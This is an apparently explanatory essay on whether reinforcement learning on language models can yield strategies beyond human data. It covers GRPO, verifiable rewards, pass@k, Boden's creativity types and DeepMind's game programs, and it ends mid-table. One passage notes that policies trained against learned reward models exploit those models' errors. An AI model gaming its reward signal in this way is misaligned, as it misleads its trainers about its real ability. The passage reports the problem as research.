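# Whether reinforcement learning on top of language models can yield strategies beyond human data

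## Background: learning by imitation, learning by trial and error, and what counts as a new strategy

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers usually build one in two stages. They first train a network to predict a very large body of human writing, which produces the *base model*. They then train the base model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the strength of models that reason at length through problems in mathematics and programming comes from this second stage.

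Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can take a language model. In board games, trial and error has produced strong play that no human had recorded, most famously in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. But a language model starts with a great deal of human knowledge, so reinforcement learning may only make it more reliable at things it could already do. The disagreement is partly about how imitation and reinforcement learning work, and partly about what people mean by "new".

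### Learning by imitation

The model receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. During training, the model incurs a penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If "Paris" follows "The capital of France is", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 80% incurs a penalty of 0.22, and one that gave it 10% incurs 2.30. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average penalty.

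This penalty depends only on how well the model matches the training text, regardless of whether the text is true or skillful. Suppose that a question appears many times in the text and that 70% of the writers who answer it make the same mistake. The model with the lowest average penalty gives the mistaken answer 70% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. A model that always answered correctly would score far worse, because it would receive an enormous penalty wherever the text contained the mistake.

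A model trained by imitation can outplay everyone it imitates. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that training on human reasoning examples caps a model's performance at the level of the examples, which is too strong as a claim about any single human source. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) first proves that if many experts answer the same kinds of question, a perfect imitator reproduces the average of their behaviour and so cannot beat the best of them. It can do better if it picks its tokens less randomly. A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly a model draws from its own probabilities, and near zero the model takes the most probable token every time. Suppose each player finds the best move 40% of the time and scatters the other 60% over six worse moves. A faithful imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time, but at near-zero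 temperature it always finds it, because low temperature works as a majority vote among the players.

They tested this on chess, with models trained only on the written moves of human games from Lichess. Models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 at near-zero temperature. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, as one would expect if the vote removes occasional blunders.

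*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform the experts it imitates. The first is averaging out their errors. The researchers trained a small language model on paragraphs by simulated experts about fictional people and places. When 100 experts were each right about only 20% of the facts and made different mistakes, the model answered more than 80% of queries correctly. The second is selection. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so an imitator's answers on law lean towards the lawyers'. The third is combination, where an answer needs two facts that come from different experts.

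These routes explain why a chatbot can know more than any one person, but they have limits. A vote corrects errors only when different people make different errors, and a good move that no human plays gets no votes. Combination can produce a new answer, but only from pieces already present in human writing.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains the model without a recorded answer to imitate. The language model serves as a *policy*, the rule by which a system picks its next action, and each action is the next token. Given a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, the model produces a group of complete attempts, or *rollouts*, which differ because it draws its tokens partly at random. A scoring rule gives each rollout a numerical reward. An optimiser then changes the model's parameters to make the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less so, and the updated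 model produces the next group. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way for 10,400 steps, directly from a base model, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question.

So the model's own attempts are its training data, and the data change as the model does. An earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compared training on correct attempts from the current model with training on correct attempts saved from the initial model. The two methods did about equally well at first, but using the current model's attempts worked clearly better once that model had become different from the initial one.

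Much depends on where the reward comes from. Most chatbot requests have no answer key, so developers rely on human judgement. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, because direct scores tend to be inconsistent. A second language model, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices and then scores the answers itself. OpenAI used this procedure for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

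In mathematics and programming, a *verifier* can replace the reward model. A verifier is a program that checks an attempt against an answer key or a suite of tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for training that makes this replacement but otherwise keeps the set-up of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model received a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The tasks were school and competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program could check.

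A reward model is trained to imitate human preferences, and a policy trained heavily against it tends to find answers that score well by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of R1-Zero's training because it had seen this happen in large runs. A verifier scores only the result, so a strange but correct solution gets the same reward as a familiar one. That is why most of the hope for strategies beyond human data rests on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

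In symbols, let x be a prompt from the training set D, y a rollout, and πθ(y | x) the probability that a policy with parameters θ produces y. Training looks for the parameters that maximise the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from D and y drawn from πθ( · | x)

With a right-or-wrong verifier, r is 1 or 0, and J(θ) is the policy's average chance of solving a problem in one attempt. Many recipes subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually a copy of the starting model. Unlike the imitation objective, the expected reward does not involve human text, and it does not reward variety either. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* that a policy can do well by putting most of its probability on a single answer, even where several are correct.

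A verifier returns only a score, so an algorithm cannot differentiate through it. *Policy-gradient* methods instead adjust the probabilities of rollouts. For each rollout, they compute ∇ log πθ(y | x), the change in parameters that would make that rollout more probable, and apply it in proportion to r − b, the reward minus a baseline b. Rollouts with rewards above the baseline become more probable, and those with rewards below it become less probable. Any baseline that does not depend on the rollout leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, and a well-chosen one makes the update less noisy.

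Older methods estimated the baseline with a second network, often about as large as the model. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses the group's own average. The quantity that multiplies the update for rollout i is its *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

When the reward comes only at the end, every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, so a wasted step in a successful rollout becomes more likely along with the step that solved the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

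Take a group of eight in which one rollout succeeds. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.331. The success gets (1 − 0.125)/0.331, which is about +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, about −0.38. Other outcomes follow in the same way:

| Successes in 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
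| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

When only one rollout in a group succeeds, it gets a large advantage, but the overall update is largest when successes and failures are evenly split. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update on a prompt is the contrast between the average successful rollout and the average failed one, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards.

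The top row of the table matters more here. When all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is what usually happens with hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, a group of eight contains no success 96% of the time. With 64 rollouts, the number in *DeepSeekMath*, the figure is still 73%. Bay and Yearick examined about 215,000 mathematics problems with measured success rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect. *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full, which makes training more efficient but doesn't help with a problem that the model never solves.

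Trial and error thus needs occasional successes, and the starting model has to supply the early ones. The model's *coverage* is how much probability it gives to correct solutions, and on how many problems. The restriction is somewhat looser than the zero row suggests, because all problems share the same parameters. Practice on easier problems may raise a harder one from no successes to a few, after which it also contributes to training. How often this happens is one of the main points in dispute.

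### What one attempt shows and what many attempts show

During training, R1-Zero's average single-attempt success rate on the AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This increase alone doesn't show that the model learned to solve new problems, because even a rise this large could come from more consistently solving problems that the base model already solved occasionally.

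To separate the two, researchers let both models try many times. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. For a single problem with success chance p per attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model's chance p of solving a problem is 0.5% per attempt, it will usually fail on a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding at least once is about 72% with k = 256 attempts and more than 99% with k = 1024. If reinforcement learning raises p from 0.5% to 50%, pass@1 grows a hundredfold, while pass@256 rises only from 72% to almost 100%. If p instead rises from exactly zero to 0.5%, pass@1 increases by only half a percentage point, while pass@256 rises from zero to 72%.

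Two models with the same average pass@1 on a benchmark can have very different pass@k. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem half of the time. At k = 256, the first is still at 50% and the second is at effectively 100%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that putting a measured success rate straight into the pass@k formula gives estimates that are too low on average. An unbiased estimate comes from sampling n attempts, with n at least k, counting the failures, and subtracting from one the chance that k attempts picked from those n without replacement would all be failures.

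Pass@k can also overstate a model's ability. In mathematics, a rollout may reach the right number by bad reasoning, and the chance that at least one does so grows with k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore checked a sample of the reasoning by hand. They also note that with an astronomically large k, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a correct solution. Pass@k is therefore informative only at values of k that are feasible to sample.

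### Three questions about novelty

Saying that reinforcement learning found a new strategy can mean any of three things. They are easy to confuse, but evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

One claim is that the strategy is *new to the record*, meaning that it appears nowhere in what humans have written or played. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004) distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that, so far as we know, nobody has had before. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to mending a torn sleeve has had an idea that is new to her, even though Shakespeare had it first. Establishing that a strategy is new to the record requires searching the record and does not require examining the starting model.

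A different claim is that the solution was *out of the base model's reach*, meaning that the base model does not produce it in any practical number of attempts. The limit on attempts is essential because a language model gives some probability to practically every sequence of tokens, so without a limit almost nothing would be out of reach. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore ask what a model can produce within finite budgets for sampling and search. They call it elicitation when training makes already reachable behaviour more likely, and creation when training changes what is reachable. What is reachable depends on the base model, the sampling method and the budget, so the same solution can be out of reach at 100 attempts and within reach at 10,000. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) goes further and argues that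 whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities is an ill-posed question until one specifies how often the base model reaches complete solutions to the task and which of the component skills it already has.

Either of these two claims can be true without the other. A model that learns through reinforcement learning to apply a textbook technique it had never managed before has gone beyond its base model but added nothing to the record. Suppose instead that a base model produces the proof of an open conjecture once in 500 attempts, and training raises this to one in two. That is *sharpening*, which means making solutions the base model could already produce more likely, but the proof is still new to the record. So even if reinforcement learning only ever sharpens, language models may not be limited to what humans have already found.

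The remaining claim is about whether the strategy is a new concept or a new arrangement of old ones. Boden's typology is the usual way to classify this. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas that people had not put together, as when physicists pictured the atom as a small solar system. *Exploratory* creativity finds unnoticed possibilities that the rules of an accepted style of thinking already allowed. Boden compares it to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) gives the example of benzene. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring. When Friedrich von Kekulé proposed one, he opened up a whole branch of chemistry.

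Even the most celebrated surprises from game-playing programs are exploratory by this standard. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, as exploratory and reserves "transformational" for cases like relativity and non-Euclidean geometry. Move 37 was already legal and did not change the rules of Go.

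Boden admits that the boundaries are soft. Any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins has objected that transformation is only exploration one level up, a search through possible rules. Boden replies that exploration leaves all the initial rules in place and transformation does not. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) also objects that the typology was developed around a human creator, with intentions and a capacity for surprise that an AI system may lack. This counts against using the typology to decide whether a machine is creative. It seems less of a problem for sorting strategies, since one can compare a proof or a move with earlier practice without knowing anything about the mind that produced it.

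Boden thought in 2009 that combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for computers. A program could generate combinations forever, but it lacked the broad knowledge needed to pick out the interesting ones. A model trained on a large share of human writing has much more of that knowledge, and a verifier, where one exists, can help select among the combinations, so new combinations are perhaps the first thing to expect from reinforcement learning on language models. Requiring a new strategy to be transformational would set a far stricter standard. On Boden's account, most of the historically new work of professional scientists and artists is exploratory, and even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring spaces that their rare transformations had opened.

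## What game-playing programs discovered, and how

Much of the evidence from board games comes from DeepMind, a London company that Google owns, and from the game of Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. DeepMind's first strong Go program began by imitating people, as a language model does. Its successors began with only the rules, so comparing the programs gives some idea of what imitation contributed.

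### From human games to the rules alone

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how DeepMind built AlphaGo, the first of these programs. A *policy network* learned to predict the moves of human experts, and policy-gradient reinforcement learning then refined it through self-play. A *value network* learned to predict the winner from a given position. During a match, a tree search used the policy network to choose which moves to examine and the value network to judge the resulting positions. Apart from the value network and the search, this is close to how today's reasoning models are built. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

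In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised both the commentators and Lee himself. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo put the chance of a human player making that move at 1 in 10,000. A program that drew its moves at random from AlphaGo's estimate of human play would therefore choose this one about once in every 10,000 visits to the position. An imitator could thus occasionally play the move, although the number is often quoted as proof that AlphaGo had left human play behind. Imitation alone would not identify the move as good, however, and AlphaGo used its value network and search for that. Imitation is also much less likely to produce longer plans. If a plan needs two such moves and their chances are independent, an imitator produces it once in 100 million attempts, and with three such moves, once in a trillion.

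AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, presented it as part of a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance without human input, which Silver later extended well beyond games. The program started from random play and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Seoul match. It ran on a single machine with four of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48.

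A second, larger AlphaGo Zero trained for about 40 days and 29 million games. DeepMind rated it against its predecessors on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning. Every program had five seconds per move.

| Player | Human games in training | Search during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | yes | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | yes | yes | 3,739 |
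| AlphaGo Master | yes | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | no | yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | no | no | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master is the most interesting row for drawing lessons about language models. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games did not limit it to human level. AlphaGo Zero then beat Master by 89 games to 11, which suggests that the human start may have weakened Master in the long run. The match isn't conclusive, because Master also used hand-designed features that AlphaGo Zero did not.

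For a cleaner comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, but only to predict human moves. It reached 60.4% accuracy on a test set of human games, better than any earlier program. At first it also played better than the self-taught program. Within 24 hours of training, the self-taught program was beating it, despite still being worse at predicting professionals' moves.

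### AlphaZero's training loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and to shogi, or Japanese chess. They called the general version AlphaZero. It has one neural network, which takes a position s and returns a list p of probabilities, one for each move, together with a number v that predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win:

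(p, v) = fθ(s)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, which start out random.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. For each move a from a position s, the tree stores three numbers: how often the search has tried the move, N(s, a), the average value of the positions it has led to, Q(s, a), and the probability that the network gave it in advance, P(s, a). Every simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score. In AlphaGo Zero, whose search AlphaZero largely kept, the score is

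Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum runs over all moves b from s, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The Q term favours moves that have led to good results so far. The other term favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that value in the average for each move that led there. If the game is over at that point, the program uses the exact result under the rules instead.

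AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then converted each move's visit count, N, into a probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where the temperature τ works much as it does in a language model. The program drew its move from these probabilities, π, and played both sides this way until the game ended with a result z of −1, 0 or +1.

Training adjusts the network on positions from these games to reduce the loss

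l = (z − v)² − π · log p + k‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the network for mispredicting the result. The last, weighted by a constant k, keeps the parameters small. The middle term is a cross-entropy, the same kind of penalty used to train a language model to predict human text, but the target is the output of the program's own search. AlphaZero therefore also learns by imitation, but it imitates a player stronger than itself, which it produces anew in every round.

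The same algorithm worked in all three games. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the world-champion program, after four hours of training, and in a 100-game match it won 28 games and drew 72. In shogi, it overtook the champion program Elmo in under two hours and won 90 of 100 games, drawing 2 and losing 8. These training times understate the computation involved, since 5,000 of Google's chips were generating games in parallel. During play, though, AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining far fewer chess positions per second, about 80,000 compared with about 70 million.

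### Why the search can teach the network

A small example shows how the search improves on the network's proposal. Suppose a position has two legal moves. The network gives the obvious one 99% and the surprising one 1%, but positions after the surprising move have a value of 0.6, against 0.1 for the obvious one. If c is 1 and the average of an untried move counts as zero, the search follows the obvious move for its first 260 simulations. By then the surprising move's exploration term is large enough for the search to try it and find its value of 0.6. The surprising move receives all the remaining 1,340 simulations, so π gives it 84%. Training then pushes the network's probability for that move from 1% towards 84%, and the next search can spend its simulations on what follows it.

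In a real search the values shift as the tree gets deeper, but the improvement comes from the same two sources. Positions further down the tree are nearer the end of the game, so they are usually easier to judge, and eventually the rules determine the result. An average over many evaluations is also less prone to error than a single one. In the ratings above, AlphaGo Zero's network was 2,130 points weaker without search than with it. Yet the network alone played about as well as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui using search, so it had learned much of what the searches found.

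The selection rule can also overlook good moves that the network considers very unlikely. If the network in the example had given the surprising move only 1 chance in 10,000, the search would have needed about a million simulations before trying it once. AlphaGo Zero has two protections against this. Its network starts out random, so it hasn't already learned to dismiss any moves. During training, the program also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the current position, with a weight of 25%, so that an unlikely move sometimes gets a serious trial. A language model trained on human text lacks the first protection, because imitation has already made some continuations very improbable.

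This loop avoids two weaknesses of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO assigns the same credit to a whole rollout, while AlphaZero's search provides a separate target for every move. With GRPO, a language model also learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. A game of Go between two random players still has a winner, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first games.

By contrast, the number of attempts was similar. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on about 5.3 million rollouts, slightly more than the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. But each of those games contained many moves, and AlphaGo Zero ran a search of 1,600 simulations to choose each move.

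### Whether the strategies were new

Winning 100–0 doesn't prove that a program has found a new strategy. It could win by making the usual moves with fewer mistakes, as a model does when it averages out the errors of the players it imitates.

The programs rediscovered much of what human players already knew. AlphaGo Zero found common human corner sequences, and at 47 hours of training it favoured one that professionals also play, though it later preferred a previously unknown variation. It mastered ladders, capturing sequences that beginners learn early, only late in training. AlphaZero independently discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, many human chess concepts can be decoded from the activity of its network, although it never saw a human game. This overlap makes it more plausible that the programs' unfamiliar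 play is also sound.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for that unfamiliar part in AlphaZero's chess. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they took a line of play that the search preferred and several that it rejected, then solved for the sparsest direction along which the preferred line scored at least as high as the others at each step. To concentrate on what the program had learned late, they used only positions where a late version of AlphaZero disagreed with another version 75 Elo points away in strength.

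Two filters removed most of the candidates. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move less than 20% of the time on positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested whether a concept was novel. The researchers compared the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity on the same number from human games, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than the human games did. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

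They then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for them, then solved new puzzles on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), reports that the four together found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level for 3 and fell for 2.

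One of the puzzles illustrates such a concept. A grandmaster developed a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square to provoke a pawn advance by Black, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but in one of the critical lines White goes on to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and continues developing. White is better at the end of this line, but would be lost without the provoked pawn advance. White gives up the queen for a long-term advantage, whereas queen sacrifices usually serve an immediate attack.

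In Boden's terms this looks like combination and exploration. Schut and colleagues say that each element of this concept was already known, but that using them together in such positions was new. The teaching result is weaker evidence than the example. There were only four players, and no comparison group studied other strong but conventional moves. Studying AlphaZero's lines may simply have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves, though the researchers think this less likely with players of this standard. Answers also counted as correct only if they agreed with AlphaZero. Still, it is hard to see how the players could have gone from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half if the moves came from calculation that people couldn't follow.

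Go provides a larger test, because thousands of professionals have been able to learn from the programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of human play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose markedly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017.

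The researchers also recorded the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen earlier in their data. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals left the known sequences earlier, and their novel moves improved. Before, a novel move scored about 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, after controlling for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.09.

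Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain why players improved. Shin and colleagues found that quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, between moves 21 and 50, by which point almost every game has become unique, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line. However, KataGo is both an example of the new style and the measure of move quality, so some of the improvement may reflect players adopting its style rather than playing better.

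The timing alone doesn't show that the programs caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that suggests they did. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had changed the distribution of opening moves only modestly and briefly. The changes were far bigger in the early twentieth century, when new openings multiplied. This contradicts Shin and colleagues less than it may seem to, because they looked at the first sixty moves, while Beheim measured only the first two, where there are few sensible options and people have tried them all. A reasonable reading is that the programs left the broad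 outline of the opening intact and changed a good deal of what follows.

### Stratego and the falling cost of self-play

Stratego, unlike chess and Go, hides information from the players. Each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a player learns the identity of an enemy piece only when two pieces fight. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, and good play involves bluffing. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier program for the game, which reached the level of human experts through self-play without search, though the best humans were still better.

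*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego. In a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. The series lasted three weeks so that Niemeijer could look for weaknesses between games, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

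The training run consisted of 163 million games and took a week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. It cost a few thousand dollars and used about one five-hundredth as much compute as DeepNash's. Part of the saving came from a custom simulator that plays millions of moves per second, and part from learning more from each game.

Ataraxos's training method matters more for language models than its score does. Unlike AlphaZero, it did not search during training. Its networks, which are transformers like those in language models, sampled moves directly from their own probabilities, and the optimiser made the moves that led to wins more likely. Training also used several controls common in language-model training, such as a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy. At test time, the program searched by sampling likely arrangements of the hidden pieces, playing out each candidate move many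 times and updating its policy once more for that decision alone.

The researchers also had to control how quickly the policy lost its randomness. When they relaxed the regularisation too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first, but then its choices narrowed, it could learn little more, and it often became easy to exploit. Relaxing it too cautiously left the program underdeveloped. Early loss of variety is also a central worry about reinforcement learning on language models, and here it occurred in a system that used no human data.

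Ataraxos shows that this simpler kind of reinforcement learning can exceed the best human play. It is weaker evidence that such learning finds new strategies, because nobody has yet done for Stratego what Schut and colleagues did for chess.

### Where self-play falls short

Superhuman programs can still have serious weaknesses. AlphaGo was ahead in its fourth game against Lee when Lee played move 78, which its networks had not predicted. AlphaGo replied with a series of poor moves and lost. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues later looked for such failures systematically, and in 2023 work they trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though they are not good at Go in general. They steer KataGo into an unusual pattern of encircled stones that it misjudges, and human experts have learned to do the same without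 a computer. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero's chess may also be open to manipulation.

A likely reason is that a program that plays only itself trains on just the positions its own play leads to. If neither side ever attempts a certain kind of trap, nothing in training corrects the program's misjudgement of it. Niemeijer found no such weakness in Ataraxos over 20 games, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because a program trained to attack it can play millions.

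Strong play can also fall short of perfect play. Kong, Ram and Yu's *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* tested AlphaZero's method on Connect Four and Chomp, two games for which a computer can calculate the best move exactly. In Chomp, players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular chocolate bar, and whoever eats the poisoned corner loses. Each position has a value called its Grundy number, and a player wins by always leaving the opponent a position whose number is zero. AlphaZero played both games well, but it did not always play the best move in Connect Four, and in Chomp it did not reliably leave its opponent a position whose number was zero.

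The researchers then added a training signal from a perfect solver. On a 10 × 11 Chomp board, this produced complete games without a mistake. On a 9 × 10 board the results were very good but not perfect, and in Connect Four the only improvement was that the first mistake came later. Training on wins and losses thus seems better suited to learning what usually works than to learning an exact rule that must hold on every move. This warrants some caution about mathematics, where a single wrong step can spoil a proof, although a proof checker can detect the error.

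### What language-model training often lacks

The game programs had several advantages that developers of language models often can't reproduce. One was an exact simulator. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go and could compute the position after any sequence of moves. A language model's next state is just as predictable, since it is the text so far plus one token. But if the task is to run a company or treat a patient, the program would also need to simulate customers or the patient's body. Sokota and colleagues are optimistic only about problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

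A game also has an unambiguous result, set by its rules, that clever phrasing cannot change. Verifiers provide a similar test for mathematics and programming, but there is no such test for an essay or a business plan.

Self-play also supplies an opponent that improves along with the program. The two players are about equally strong, so wins and losses stay roughly balanced however good the program becomes. GRPO's update is largest at a similar balance, when about half of the attempts succeed. In a fixed collection of mathematics problems, the easier ones gradually become too easy while the hardest remain impossible, so someone has to keep finding problems of the right difficulty.

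Go also offers fewer choices. A player has at most 361 points to choose from, plus a pass, and AlphaGo Zero's games ended after at most 722 moves. A language model typically chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more, and a long solution can run to many thousands of tokens. Most tokens are implausible at any given point, so the effective choice is much smaller, but the model learns to rule them out by imitating human text. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues suggest that simple moves and win-or-lose results may have made Go easier to learn even compared with chess.

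Finally, language models are usually trained without search, although there are exceptions such as AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal proofs. AlphaZero's search turned a 1% move into an 84% target in the example above, but without search the best target available is the model's own most successful attempt. Ataraxos's results suggest that search is the easiest of the five advantages to give up. It surpassed the best human player with no search in training, but it had the other four advantages, and it learned from 163 million games whose results were decided by the rules.

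## The view that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely

A language model trained without a search like AlphaZero's learns only from its own attempts. Many researchers have concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only makes solutions the base model could already produce more likely. If they are right, anyone with a verifier could get the same solutions by sampling the base model enough times.

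### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues tested this in April 2025 by comparing open models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, along with versions that another group had trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to the AIME. They also tested two programming models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems with images.

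Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability, and most attempts could be up to 16,384 tokens long. The largest k was 128 on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the AIME.

The trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them in every model family and on every benchmark tested. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Two models with stronger training recipes led by nearly 30 points on the AIME with one attempt, but their base models still overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

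Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model has a 2% chance of solving each on a given attempt. If training raises one chance to 90% and drops the other to zero, the average success rate rises from 2% to 45%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem, however many attempts it gets.

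| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 34 | 49.7% | 50% |
| 35 | 50.7% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

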